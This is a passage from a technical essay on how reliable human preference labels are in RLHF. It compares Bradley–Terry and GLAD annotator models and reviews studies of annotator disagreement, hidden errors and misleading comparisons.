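The numbers are illustrative. Annotators who miss the false step don't mark the wrong solution down for it, so they rate the two solutions roughly equally and are close to guessing. If good layout also raises their rating of the wrong solution slightly, most of them choose it. Better presentation alone can therefore turn a hidden difference into a misleading comparison.

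Contested comparisons don't fit in the table. They violate the assumption that each answer has a single true value, so there is no shared gap in value to enter.

### Ability multiplied by the gap

Sun and colleagues also let annotators differ in skill. In the notation used here, their formula is

accuracy = σ(α|Δ|)

Bradley–Terry with annotator ability is the special case of GLAD's σ(αβ) in which the ease β equals the size of the reward gap. In plain Bradley–Terry, every annotator also has an ability α of 1.

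*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to train simulated robots from the preferences of several experts, and points out the relation to GLAD. Its α is a "trust" value, which can be negative for an expert who reliably prefers the worse behaviour. The gradient for α is the gap multiplied by the difference between the label and the model's prediction. GLAD's update for ability has the same form, with ease in place of the gap.

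GLAD estimates an item's ease from that item's own few labels. In the Bradley–Terry version, ease comes from the reward gap, which a reward model computes from the two answers using what it has learned from all the other comparisons. The practical advantage is that Hosseini and colleagues need only one label per comparison, which is too few for GLAD. The drawback is that, for an annotator with a given positive ability, the only hard comparisons are near ties.

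Sun and colleagues present this as a reasonable starting point, citing psychological research to support the assumption that people find it harder to tell two answers apart when their true scores are similar. They also state a more general version, in which accuracy can be any increasing function of the gap that stays between 50% and 100%. This version still excludes hidden differences, where accuracy does not rise with the gap, and misleading comparisons, where accuracy falls below 50%.

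Sun and colleagues give figures for how accurate labels would be if reward gaps followed a normal distribution. When the annotators' ability multiplied by the standard deviation of the gap equals 1, they label 67.5% of comparisons correctly. Accuracy rises to 72.5% when the product is 1.41, 77.8% when it is 2, and 84.3% when it is 3.16. The paper attaches these figures to the variance of a single answer's score, but they fit the variance of the gap, which is twice as large. Only the product matters, so if it starts at 1, doubling either the annotators' ability or the typical gap raises accuracy from 67.5% to 77.8%.

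Sun and colleagues therefore advise developers who cannot find better annotators to give their annotators answers that differ more. They prove that, for a broad class of score distributions, pairing answers to different prompts increases the difference on average. The advice is sound for near ties but helps much less with solution B, because an annotator who has missed the false step will also overrate that solution against an answer to any other prompt.

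### What a wrong label costs

The claim about RLHF concerns labels that fail where they matter, so the error rate alone is not enough. A simple measure of the cost is the quality a developer would expect to lose by trusting the label, which is the reward gap multiplied by the chance of error. (How much a wrong label harms a trained model is a further question.)

Under Bradley–Terry with ability, the chance of error is 1 − σ(α|Δ|), so

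expected cost = |Δ| / (1 + e^(α|Δ|))

The expected loss from annotator errors is largest at an intermediate gap, because annotators are wrong nearly half the time when the gap is close to zero but lose almost nothing, while mistakes at very wide gaps would do more harm but hardly ever happen. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x (x − 1) = 1, where x = α|Δ|, so the peak is at x ≈ 1.28. At that point annotators are wrong 22% of the time, and the expected loss reaches its maximum of about 0.28/α.

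The table gives the cost for annotators with an ability of 1. The last column uses a fixed error rate of 45% for every gap instead of the Bradley–Terry link.

| Reward gap | Error rate under Bradley–Terry | Expected cost | Expected cost at a 45% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 2.25 |

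In the Bradley–Terry columns, the labels most likely to be wrong are among those that lose the least reward. The same effect appears across a whole dataset. If ability is 1 and the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 (the 67.5% case above), 32.5% of labels are wrong, but they account for only about 24% of the total reward gap because mistakes fall mostly on the closer pairs.

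If ease is separate from the gap, as GLAD allows, that reassurance no longer holds, because annotators can err often even when the gap is wide. At a gap of 3 and an error rate of 45%, the expected loss is 1.35, fifteen times that of the near tie with the same error rate. As ease falls towards zero, the expected loss approaches half the gap, however wide the gap is. In a misleading comparison, it exceeds half the gap.

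So someone who believes the Bradley–Terry model can accept that labels fail on hard comparisons and still deny that this matters much. The worry about RLHF depends on comparisons with both a wide gap and a high error rate, and Bradley–Terry rules these out by assumption unless the annotators are poor on everything. An annotator with a 45% error rate at a gap of 3 would have an ability of 0.067, and would also be wrong 42% of the time at a gap of 5.

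The ceiling of 0.28/α is a little too low even for ordinary comparisons, because it leaves out slips such as clicking the wrong button. Hosseini and colleagues describe an older method, Crowd-BT, in which an annotator reports the opposite of their judgement with some fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, the error rate at a gap of 3 roughly doubles to 9%, and the expected loss keeps growing at very wide gaps. The error rate still falls as the gap widens, so Crowd-BT doesn't allow for hidden differences either.

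### Whose gap is it?

A defender of Bradley–Terry could reply that Δ was meant to be the difference in quality that the annotator perceives, not the true difference. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the reward stands for whatever aspects of an answer the annotator actually uses. On that reading, annotators who choose the better solution 55% of the time see a small gap, and the formula describes them correctly.

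This keeps the formula correct but makes it irrelevant to the worry. A reward model that fits the 55% exactly will score the correct solution ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 points above the wrong one, whether the true gap is 0.2 or 3, because the labels are the same in both cases. If the true gap is 3, the developer will see a near tie in the scores and have no sign that anything is missing. To ask whether labels fail on important comparisons, we need to define the gap independently of what annotators notice.

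Economists and psychologists have a model of choice that keeps the two apart. He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, study a family of models in which the probability of choosing option i over option j is

P(i preferred to j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j))

Here u is the value of an option, F is an increasing function, and d measures how different the two options are. He and Natenzon trace the model to the psychologist Halff in 1976 and list the logit model, which has the same form as Bradley–Terry, among its special cases. For a comparison of two answers, u(i) − u(j) would be the reward gap, and the whole ratio would correspond to GLAD's ease. Dividing by d can bring accuracy close to 50% but never below it, so the model can represent hidden differences but not misleading comparisons. The same is true of GLAD for annotators with positive ability.

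The ratio also allows for the reverse case, a tiny gap that nearly everyone sees. Suppose one answer is a correct solution to the average-speed problem and the other is a copy with one misspelt word. The copy is only slightly worse, but the answers are otherwise identical, so nearly every annotator will choose the original.

This pair leads to a test that needs no answer key. Suppose annotators choose the original over the misspelt copy 95% of the time, and the misspelt copy over an equally polished wrong solution 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds add up, so annotators should choose the original over the wrong solution 96% of the time. That is hard to believe, since correcting a spelling mistake doesn't help anyone find a false step in the wrong solution. The real figure is probably still around 55%. He and Natenzon prove that their family of models has a single testable implication,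 which they call moderate transitivity. In essence, annotators must choose the original over the wrong solution at least as often as the lower of the other two rates, here 55%, whereas Bradley–Terry requires at least the higher rate, 95%.

A developer with enough labels on linked comparisons could therefore test whether difficulty is more than closeness in value. GLAD can't test this because it treats every comparison as a separate item and doesn't track when two comparisons share an answer.

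Evidence from choices between lotteries suggests that near ties are not the main source of mistakes. Economists can calculate what is at stake in these choices, and Enke and Shubatt (2023) found that a choice's complexity accounts for a larger share of estimated errors than how close the person is to being indifferent. The errors are estimates from a model, though, and lotteries are very different from chatbot answers.

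### What GLAD would make of each kind

Suppose many annotators, all with an ability of 1, label each comparison, so that priors hardly matter. In both the near tie and the hidden difference, 55% choose the better answer, so GLAD gives both comparisons an ease of 0.2. The second premise is true for the hidden difference, because the comparison depends on an error that people miss and GLAD rates it as hard. But the ease value contains no information about the reward gap, so a developer can't use it to tell which of the two would be worth sending to an expert.

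In the misleading comparison, 73% of annotators choose the wrong solution. GLAD infers that the solution they chose is correct and that the comparison has an ease of 1, higher than that of the near tie. If the polish were more convincing and 95% chose the wrong solution, the ease would rise to about 3. The premise is false here because most annotators are wrong. How often real annotators do worse than chance is an empirical question, but where they do, a stronger illusion raises the estimated ease.

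Contested comparisons raise the opposite problem. If 60% of annotators prefer the long answer about necklaces, GLAD gives the comparison an ease of 0.4 and implies that the other 40% made a mistake. Whitehill and colleagues described an infinitely difficult image as "very ambiguous". That description suits a blurred photograph, which still has a correct label, but the necklace comparison has none.

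### How much disagreement is about taste

Zhang and colleagues used individual annotators' labels to show that contested comparisons are common in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a comparison as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, but excluded those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, which removes many near ties. By this measure, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

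The researchers then read samples of these comparisons to find out why people disagreed. They settled on ten causes, and a comparison could have several. These are the most relevant ones, as shares of the diverging comparisons they analysed:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
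| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

One user in HelpSteer2 told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error, although reward modelling usually treats it as noise.

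The samples are small. The researchers built the scheme on 100 comparisons from each dataset and checked it on 50 more from each, where three of them agreed moderately well about the causes (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The shares could easily be off by several points, but only a much larger error would overturn the finding that style matters more than mistakes.

The row for errors is the most relevant to the claim about RLHF. Multiplying it by the share of comparisons that diverge gives between 5% and 6% of all comparisons in both datasets. In one example from the paper, a question is about finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and an answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be hard to detect and that annotators may also differ on how much an error matters. The 5% to 6% includes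 errors that annotators noticed but judged differently, and it excludes errors that they all missed, since those comparisons show no divergence. It is therefore not an estimate of how often annotators miss errors.

In this data, low agreement mostly means that a comparison is contested. A developer who fitted GLAD and sent the comparisons with the lowest ease to experts would spend much of the money on contested questions, such as whether an answer about necklaces should have 53 words or 356.

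The ability estimates would also be less accurate. Colleagues who like long answers will often outvote an annotator who likes short ones, so that annotator's vote counts for less on the average-speed problem, even if they are good at spotting false steps. Taste can also produce correct labels by accident. Someone who always prefers the shorter answer will choose solution A over solution B without noticing anything wrong with the arithmetic.

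Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer instead of a single score. A large variance suggests that annotators will disagree. They tested how well the model identifies the comparisons on which annotators strongly disagree, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref it scored 0.62, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 0.46. This modest improvement helps distinguish a near tie from a split over taste, but not a split over taste from a hidden difference, because the labels spread out in the same way in both cases.

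### Is there a correct label to miss?

If so much disagreement is about taste, it may not make sense to call any preference label wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth the way labels in a mathematical dataset are. People make these judgements under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry. Three papers from 2026 examine this question further.

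The most sceptical paper is by Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that many labels don't reflect any preference, let alone a correct one. They draw on sixty years of survey research, in which people regularly answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. To look for this in RLHF data, they compared the scores that the same person gave to identical or very similar content in two datasets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

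One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a rewording of the same request. The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content by their likely cause. They attributed 57% to raters having no real opinion and 32% to opinions made up on the spot. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, and the researchers relied on their own judgement of whether the content could support an opinion.

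Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer statistical models could account for all this, for example by adding a term for each item. GLAD is one such model. They accept that such models exist but argue that a label with no opinion behind it should be treated differently from one that reflects a real but unusual taste. A single noise parameter doesn't distinguish the two, and GLAD's ease is likewise low in both cases.

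They also concede that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. That applies when the other answer is gibberish, but not to solution B, whose error is large but not obvious. An annotator who hasn't spotted the false step has to base their preference on something else, such as the layout, and that preference may well be stable even though the label is wrong.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework for studying the question with data. It splits the causes of a label into the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits, passing conditions such as tiredness, and differences in how people interpret the item. It adds these effects together on a common scale, as the Rasch model does. The framework allows an error to be defined either as a label that differs from the consensus (*shared truth*)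 or as one the annotator would reject on reflection (*individual truth*).

They applied both definitions to 500 items in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators explained each label in writing, and two months later they judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Under a shared truth, ambiguous items had 9.05 times the odds of error, which raises the error rate for an otherwise typical item from about 6% to about 35%. Under individual truth, the odds were 0.68 times as high, a fall from about 8% to about 6%, so annotators were, if anything, slightly more likely to stand by their labels on ambiguous items.

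Part of the ninefold increase results from the method, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of the labels, and items that divide annotators will contain more departures from the consensus. The reversal under the other definition is more informative, because it shows that whether labels on hard items are less accurate can depend on what the labels are compared with, even in the same data. GLAD compares labels only with the shared truth, which it has to estimate from the votes.

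Neither definition is right for the average-speed problem. If most annotators choose solution B, the consensus is wrong. If an annotator rereads solution B two months later and still finds it convincing, the label passes the individual test even though 45 km/h is not the average speed. Chew and colleagues caution that annotators may agree with one another because they share a shortcut rather than a valid interpretation. The claim about RLHF relies on a third standard, which is independent of the annotators.

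Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives the clearest account of when that standard applies. Coyne, a philosopher, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- *Extension*: they apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. A label is wrong if the developers would have chosen differently.
- *Evidence*: they help to establish a fact, which may be a fact about the world or about what a community believes. A label is wrong if it misstates that fact.
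- *Authority*: they decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public. If they keep within reason, there is no separate standard by which their choice could be wrong.

Published projects give annotators different roles, often implicitly. Coyne classes the work of Ouyang and colleagues as extension, because they said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Researchers at Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and Coyne classes that work as evidence. The right check also depends on the role. Agreement between annotators is a sensible measure when they are all trying to find the same fact, but not when they represent a public that disagrees.

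Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role to suit the question. Tone and style are largely up to the developer. Whether a word is offensive depends on what a community thinks. But whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine is an objective matter, and annotators who judge it should have the relevant knowledge. The average-speed problem also has an objectively correct answer. This answers the sceptical argument for the comparisons that the claim about RLHF concerns, because one of solutions A and B is wrong even if people have no settled preference between them or prefer B for good reasons of style.

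A typical preference label covers all of an answer's qualities at once. An annotator who picks the "more helpful" answer has weighed correctness against length, tone and layout, and the recorded choice doesn't show how. Coyne therefore proposes collecting separate labels for separate qualities, with different annotators and instructions for each, though this leaves open how developers should combine them. Separate labels would take much of the disagreement about taste out of the data on correctness, so GLAD's ease would come closer to measuring how hard an error is to find. But the error would be just as hard to find. Annotators asked only which solution is correct no longer have to weigh brevity against headings, but they still have to notice that the driver spends twice as long at the lower speed.

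## Evidence that labels on hard items are less reliable

Testing the first premise, that labels on harder items are less accurate, requires correct answers and a measure of difficulty, both obtained independently of the labels being tested. Few studies have both. Even the Duchenne experiment, which had expert labels, estimated difficulty from the votes. Studies of preference data rarely have correct answers, so they measure agreement between people or one person's consistency over time.

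### Weak preferences and strong ones

Many datasets record how much better the annotator found the chosen answer. If a weak preference is a sign of a hard comparison, other annotators should contradict it more often than a strong one. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on the HelpSteer3 preference data. For each comparison, they held out one annotator's label at a time. If the remaining labels all favored the same answer, they averaged the strength of those preferences, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and checked whether the held-out annotator had chosen that answer too. The study therefore measures difficulty by how weak the other annotators' preferences were, and its outcome is whether the held-out annotator agreed with them.

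| Average strength of the others' preference | Held-out labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The direction of the gap fits the premise, and a larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 held-out labels, had a similar gap of 4.2 points. But the figures are far too high to describe how often annotators agree in general.

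Counting only the comparisons on which the other annotators were unanimous excludes many hard ones. If half of all comparisons are so easy that everyone chooses the same answer, and annotators choose between two answers at random on the other half, two annotators will agree 75% of the time. But a comparison on which two annotators have agreed is twice as likely to be easy as hard, so a third annotator will agree with them 83% of the time. The rule inflates the figures for both weak and strong preferences, because it drops divisive comparisons from both groups.

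The published counts imply that, with three labels per comparison, all three annotators agreed on 2,349 comparisons and split two to one on 118. A split comparison is counted only once, when the held-out annotator is the dissenter, because holding out either of the others leaves two who disagree, and the rule discards that case. Agreement on these comparisons was 96.8% over all pairs of annotators and 98.4% under the rule, so the rule roughly halves the measured disagreement rate.

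The filter that Wang and colleagues applied before releasing the data matters much more, because it kept only sets of three labels within two points of one another. Their scale has no zero, so −1 and +1 are already two points apart. Annotators in a retained set can therefore prefer different answers only if all three said "slightly better", since a label of "better" or "much better" is at least three points from any label for the other answer. The filter guarantees the two figures of 100%, whatever the annotators thought. All 118 disagreements had to fall in the weakest group, the roughly 1,750 held-out labels where both other annotators had said "slightly better", and agreement there was about 93%.

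*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement before and after the same kind of filter on an older NVIDIA dataset. Weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels and 0.843 after the filter dropped 10% of the comparisons. Also dropping comparisons whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The annotators and their instructions were the same, so the filtering alone accounts for the rise.

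Khorasani and colleagues point out that they observed neither the true reward gap nor the amount of noise, so a stronger preference could reflect a wider gap or less noise in judging the same gap. The weak preferences could therefore come from near ties or from hidden differences.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)* measured consistency by asking the same people twice. After three days, ten participants judged a total of 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. Each comparison answered a query from the participant's own ChatGPT history, and only one of the two answers drew on personal details about the participant. The measure of difficulty here is the participant's own strength of preference. Participants preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly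 better".

The sample is too small for the 15-point gap to be strong evidence. The gap's 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +37 points, even if we treat the 75 judgements as independent, which they are not. The scale also makes strong preferences look more stable. An answer of "about the same" counted as a change, and it is one step from "slightly better" but two from "much better". Some of the gap may therefore come from people who moved one step along the scale without really changing their minds.

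More surprisingly, about a quarter of the strong preferences did not recur. The task was more personal than most annotation work, but the result is further reason to doubt that the 100% in HelpSteer3 reflects the annotators themselves.

Annotators can also report their confidence, as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers did on a scale from 1 to 9 when comparing summaries. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, had a language model label the same kind of pairs and found that it matched the human choice less often when the human had been less confident. They measure accuracy against the human label, so a mismatch may be the model's mistake or the person's. They also found that labelers' confidence rose with the gap between the scores a large reward model gave the two summaries. This suggests that the less confident labelers were mostly comparing summaries of nearly equal quality,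 or summaries whose differences the reward model also could not detect.

### Close rivals and hesitant readers

Researchers can also make comparisons harder by taking both answers from systems of similar quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank long research reports from six automated systems, mostly on computer science questions. The two experts who judged each comparison agreed 55.3% of the time when the reports came from the two best systems and 73.1% when they came from the best and the worst. Difficulty here means how close the two systems are in the overall ranking, which came from the same experts' judgements, and the outcome is again agreement.

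Agreement over all six systems was 55.0%, so the two best systems were no harder to compare than the average pair, and the gap arose because the best and worst systems were easier to compare. If every pair was compared equally often, each was compared about 40 times, and the margin of error on the 18-point gap would just about include zero. For sets of three systems, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, with agreement of 57.0% for the three best and 64.1% for three of clearly different quality.

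Ties explain much of the low agreement. The experts could declare a tie, and Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other named a winner. Under a more lenient rule, overall agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9%. The paper describes this rule as half credit, but half credit could raise agreement to 77.5% at most, so those cases probably received full credit. If so, the experts named opposite winners only about 17% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether either report was better, as we would expect when two reports are nearly tied.

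Another approach uses hesitation as the measure of difficulty and agreement between annotators as the outcome. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They blurred the text except around the mouse cursor, so they could record what each annotator read and in what order. In about 18% of cases, an annotator went back and forth between the two answers. Annotators who disagreed with one another did this more often, and they also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315.

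However, effort is an unreliable sign of difficulty. Annotators who reread any part of the text were more likely to agree, and annotators did not reread more when the two answers were similar in meaning. Rereading may mean that an annotator is stuck or just careful.

Annotators in this study also often skipped the later parts of an answer, especially the answer they rejected. Yet those who agreed had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed (58% and 57%). If a solution has a subtle error near the end, several annotators may never reach it and still agree on a label. The answers averaged only about 140 words, and the researchers had excluded the longest tenth of the comparisons, so annotators may well skip more of a long proof.

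The preference studies therefore support a narrower claim than the first premise, namely that labels tend to be less repeatable when annotators feel unsure or when the two answers come from similar systems. Near ties are enough to produce that pattern. An annotator who misses the false step in solution B has no particular reason to feel unsure and may well call B "much better", so the comparison would count as easy by the measures used in these studies.

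### Why hard items collect wrong labels

Image datasets offer a test of label accuracy because people have relabelled some of them more carefully. ImageNet-Hard defines difficulty by model failure, and contains images that a strong classifier could not recognise in any of 324 zoomed crops. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) estimates that about 36% of its labels are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 40%. The figure for the ordinary ImageNet validation set is 11.1%.

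This looks like strong support for the premise, but much of it comes from the way the benchmark's builders chose the images. Take a clear photograph of a dog that carries the label "cat". Every good classifier answers "dog", and the benchmark counts every one of them as wrong. A builder who keeps the images that all classifiers fail will keep this one, although nothing about it is hard. Guo writes the effect as a formula:

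share of wrong labels among the kept images = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels before selection, c is the share of wrongly labelled images the builder keeps, and f is the share of all images the builder keeps. Choosing images by failure raises the error rate whenever c is larger than f.

In Guo's strictest test on ImageNet, 66 classifiers all failed on the same 3.8% of images, and 61% of those had a wrong label. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a c of about 21%, meaning that all 66 failed on about 21% of the wrongly labelled images, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images they all failed on were the kind a builder would hope for, correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the models recognised.

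A human check after selection can remove the effect. For ImageNet-A, another set of images that classifiers get wrong, people picked out the clear pictures of single objects. Guo found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample from it, no more than in ImageNet as a whole, but the sample had only 140 usable images, all judged by one annotator. Part of the estimate for ImageNet-Hard depends on the same annotator, who missed some wrong labels on test images. Correcting for those misses raises the estimate from 36% to 44%.

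Guo's result is still useful to developers because it suggests that labels on items that models keep failing are worth rechecking. But it doesn't show that difficulty caused the errors. The same problem would arise with preference data if a developer defined hard comparisons as those where a reward model's prediction differs from the label, because an annotator's slip on an easy comparison would make it look hard. GLAD has a milder version of the problem, since a single dissenting label lowers a comparison's estimated ease by the same amount whether the annotator struggled with the comparison or clicked the wrong button.

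People also agree less on image questions that models get wrong. In VQA v2, ten people answered each question, and Guo calls the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of the questions in the sample, but for 66% of those that six models all got wrong. Some of these questions are probably hard for both people and models. Others have several reasonable answers, but the benchmark accepts only one, so they resemble contested comparisons.

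### Judging answers that have a key

Language tasks with known answers resemble RLHF more closely. In *Rubrik's Cube (2025)*, a study of how to evaluate explanations, annotators averaged almost 84% accuracy on reading comprehension and about 52% on essay scoring. The paper calls essay scoring the hardest task because annotators were least accurate on it. Labels on harder tasks are therefore less accurate by definition, so the comparison cannot test whether difficulty makes labels less reliable.

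Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, avoided this circularity. They asked one group of people how likely an average person would be to fail each question, and used the answers to rate the difficulty of questions from five domains, including addition, anagrams and science, from 0 to 100. In a separate study, participants judged whether language models' answers to such questions were correct. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how accurate these judgments were.

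Participants often accepted wrong answers at almost every level of difficulty, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. The models made more mistakes as the questions got harder, but participants did not reject more answers.

This pattern can make labels less accurate even if people are no worse at spotting errors on hard questions. Suppose, for illustration, that they accept 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones at every level of difficulty. If a model is wrong on 10% of the easy questions, 86% of their verdicts on those questions are right. If it is wrong on 60% of the hard ones, only 66% of their verdicts are right, because the model makes more errors for them to miss. GLAD has no term for this effect, so the drop in accuracy would have to appear as lower ease.

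The anagrams also show that a problem can be hard to solve and easy to check. On the calibrated scale, about 97% of people would fail to unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", yet anyone can check the answer "acknowledgements" letter by letter. The average-speed problem is closer to the reverse, since the arithmetic is simple but the mistake in solution B is easy to overlook. Preference labels depend on how hard an answer is to check, which a measure of how hard the question is to solve can miss.

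Zhou and colleagues give the best evidence here for the first premise, but most of their participants were not experts, they judged single answers instead of choosing between two, and the most capable model was GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, and their remaining mistakes may be harder or easier to notice.

In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for subtle errors in solutions written by language models and marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if those three disagreed. The table gives the share of solutions on which the first three experts all agreed.

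| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Difficulty is measured by the level of the problem set, and the outcome is how often the experts agreed. They agreed less often on harder problems, and much less often when a solution contained an error. Part of the gap between solutions with and without errors comes from the task, because experts who all see that a solution is wrong can still disagree about which step went wrong first. This can't explain the whole decline with difficulty, though. On solutions without an error, the experts only had to agree that nothing was wrong, and agreement still fell from 96% to 80% as the problems got harder.

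The true decline may be steeper. The table leaves out about 30% of the solutions, which Zheng and colleagues discarded because no three of the five experts gave the same answer. The experts also had the reference solution beside them. The researchers supplied it after the experts reported hesitating over problems they were unsure how to solve, which made their work slower and less reliable. RLHF annotators who judge a new proof usually have no reference solution.

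The same study contains a small check on accuracy. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain a wrong step, so experts who agree that every step is right have missed an error. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, nearly all of them olympiad problems. But the experts could see from the reference that the final answer was wrong, so they knew there was an error to find. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of how well an annotator would judge solution B, where nothing warns them that 45 km/h is wrong.

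The first premise is therefore plausible but unproven for hidden differences. A direct test would show annotators pairs of solutions in which exactly one is correct, without a reference answer, and count how often they choose the correct one as the error becomes harder to find. The closest experiments are those in which people judge persuasive wrong answers.

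## When annotators are wrong more often than chance

If solution B's headings and confident tone persuade most readers to choose it, accuracy on the average-speed comparison falls below 50%. GLAD cannot represent this for annotators with positive ability α. Its ease parameter β is always positive, so their probability of labeling an item correctly, σ(αβ), approaches 50% on the hardest items but never falls below it.

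Negative ability in GLAD cannot represent an annotator who is wrong more often than chance only on certain items, because ability belongs to a person and applies to every item they label. An annotator with negative ability would also choose gibberish over a good answer. Someone who does well on ordinary comparisons but is misled by solution B has positive ability, so GLAD can only treat their wrong label as random error.

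### Five votes for solution B

Suppose five annotators, each with an ability of 1, all choose solution B in a comparison with an ease of e ≈ 2.72, the median of GLAD's prior. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 15. With an even prior, the probability under GLAD that B is wrong is then roughly 1 in 800,000.

Fitting the ease to these votes makes the estimate worse. The best-fitting ease for a unanimous vote of five is 3.95, which makes the comparison easier than the median item and lowers GLAD's estimated chance of error to about 1 in 380 million. A developer who used GLAD to choose the hardest comparisons for a mathematician would not send this one. Even if a mathematician with an ability of 3 had voted for solution A, GLAD would still favour solution B, because the other five annotators have a combined ability of 5.

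### The same votes at 80% and 20% accuracy

Annotators who are each right 20% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as annotators who are right 80% of the time, on 68% of comparisons. Looking at how larger groups split doesn't help, as the figures for five independent annotators show:

| Accuracy of each annotator | 5–0 votes | 4–1 votes | 3–2 votes | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
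| 80% on every comparison | 32.8% | 41.6% | 25.6% | 94% |
| 20% on every comparison | 32.8% | 41.6% | 25.6% | 6% |
| 80% on half, 20% on the other half | 32.8% | 41.6% | 25.6% | 50% |

A developer who has only the votes can't distinguish the three cases. Under GLAD's prior, most annotators have positive ability, so its estimates would match the first row in all three. High agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the developer already has reason to think that few comparisons are misleading.

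### Mistakes that annotators share

The figure of 1 in 800,000 comes from multiplying the five annotators' chances of error. That is valid if, given the correct answer and the item's ease, one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. With solution B, the same headings and plausible last step influence all five annotators, so the fifth vote adds little information to the first.

A rough calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose each annotator is wrong 80% of the time on a misleading 1% of comparisons and right 94% of the time on the rest, as GLAD implies at an ease of e. A unanimous vote of five is then wrong about once in 220 cases, and nearly all of these errors come from the misleading 1%.

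Real crowds do make shared mistakes of this kind. In *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015) studied Galaxy Zoo 2, where volunteers classify images of galaxies and other objects in the sky. On 23% of the tasks, the majority opinion of 20 people differed from the correct answer. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone. They also explain that a difficulty parameter like GLAD's is not enough, because it indicates that a worker is likely to make a mistake but not which mistake, and so gives no reason to expect everyone to make the same one.

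Working conditions can have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators often work under the same conditions, so the resulting biases may be correlated, and quality control based on agreement then fails to remove them. For example, a tight time limit might make every annotator stop reading before the false step and judge solution B by its opening.

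### Giving an item a sign

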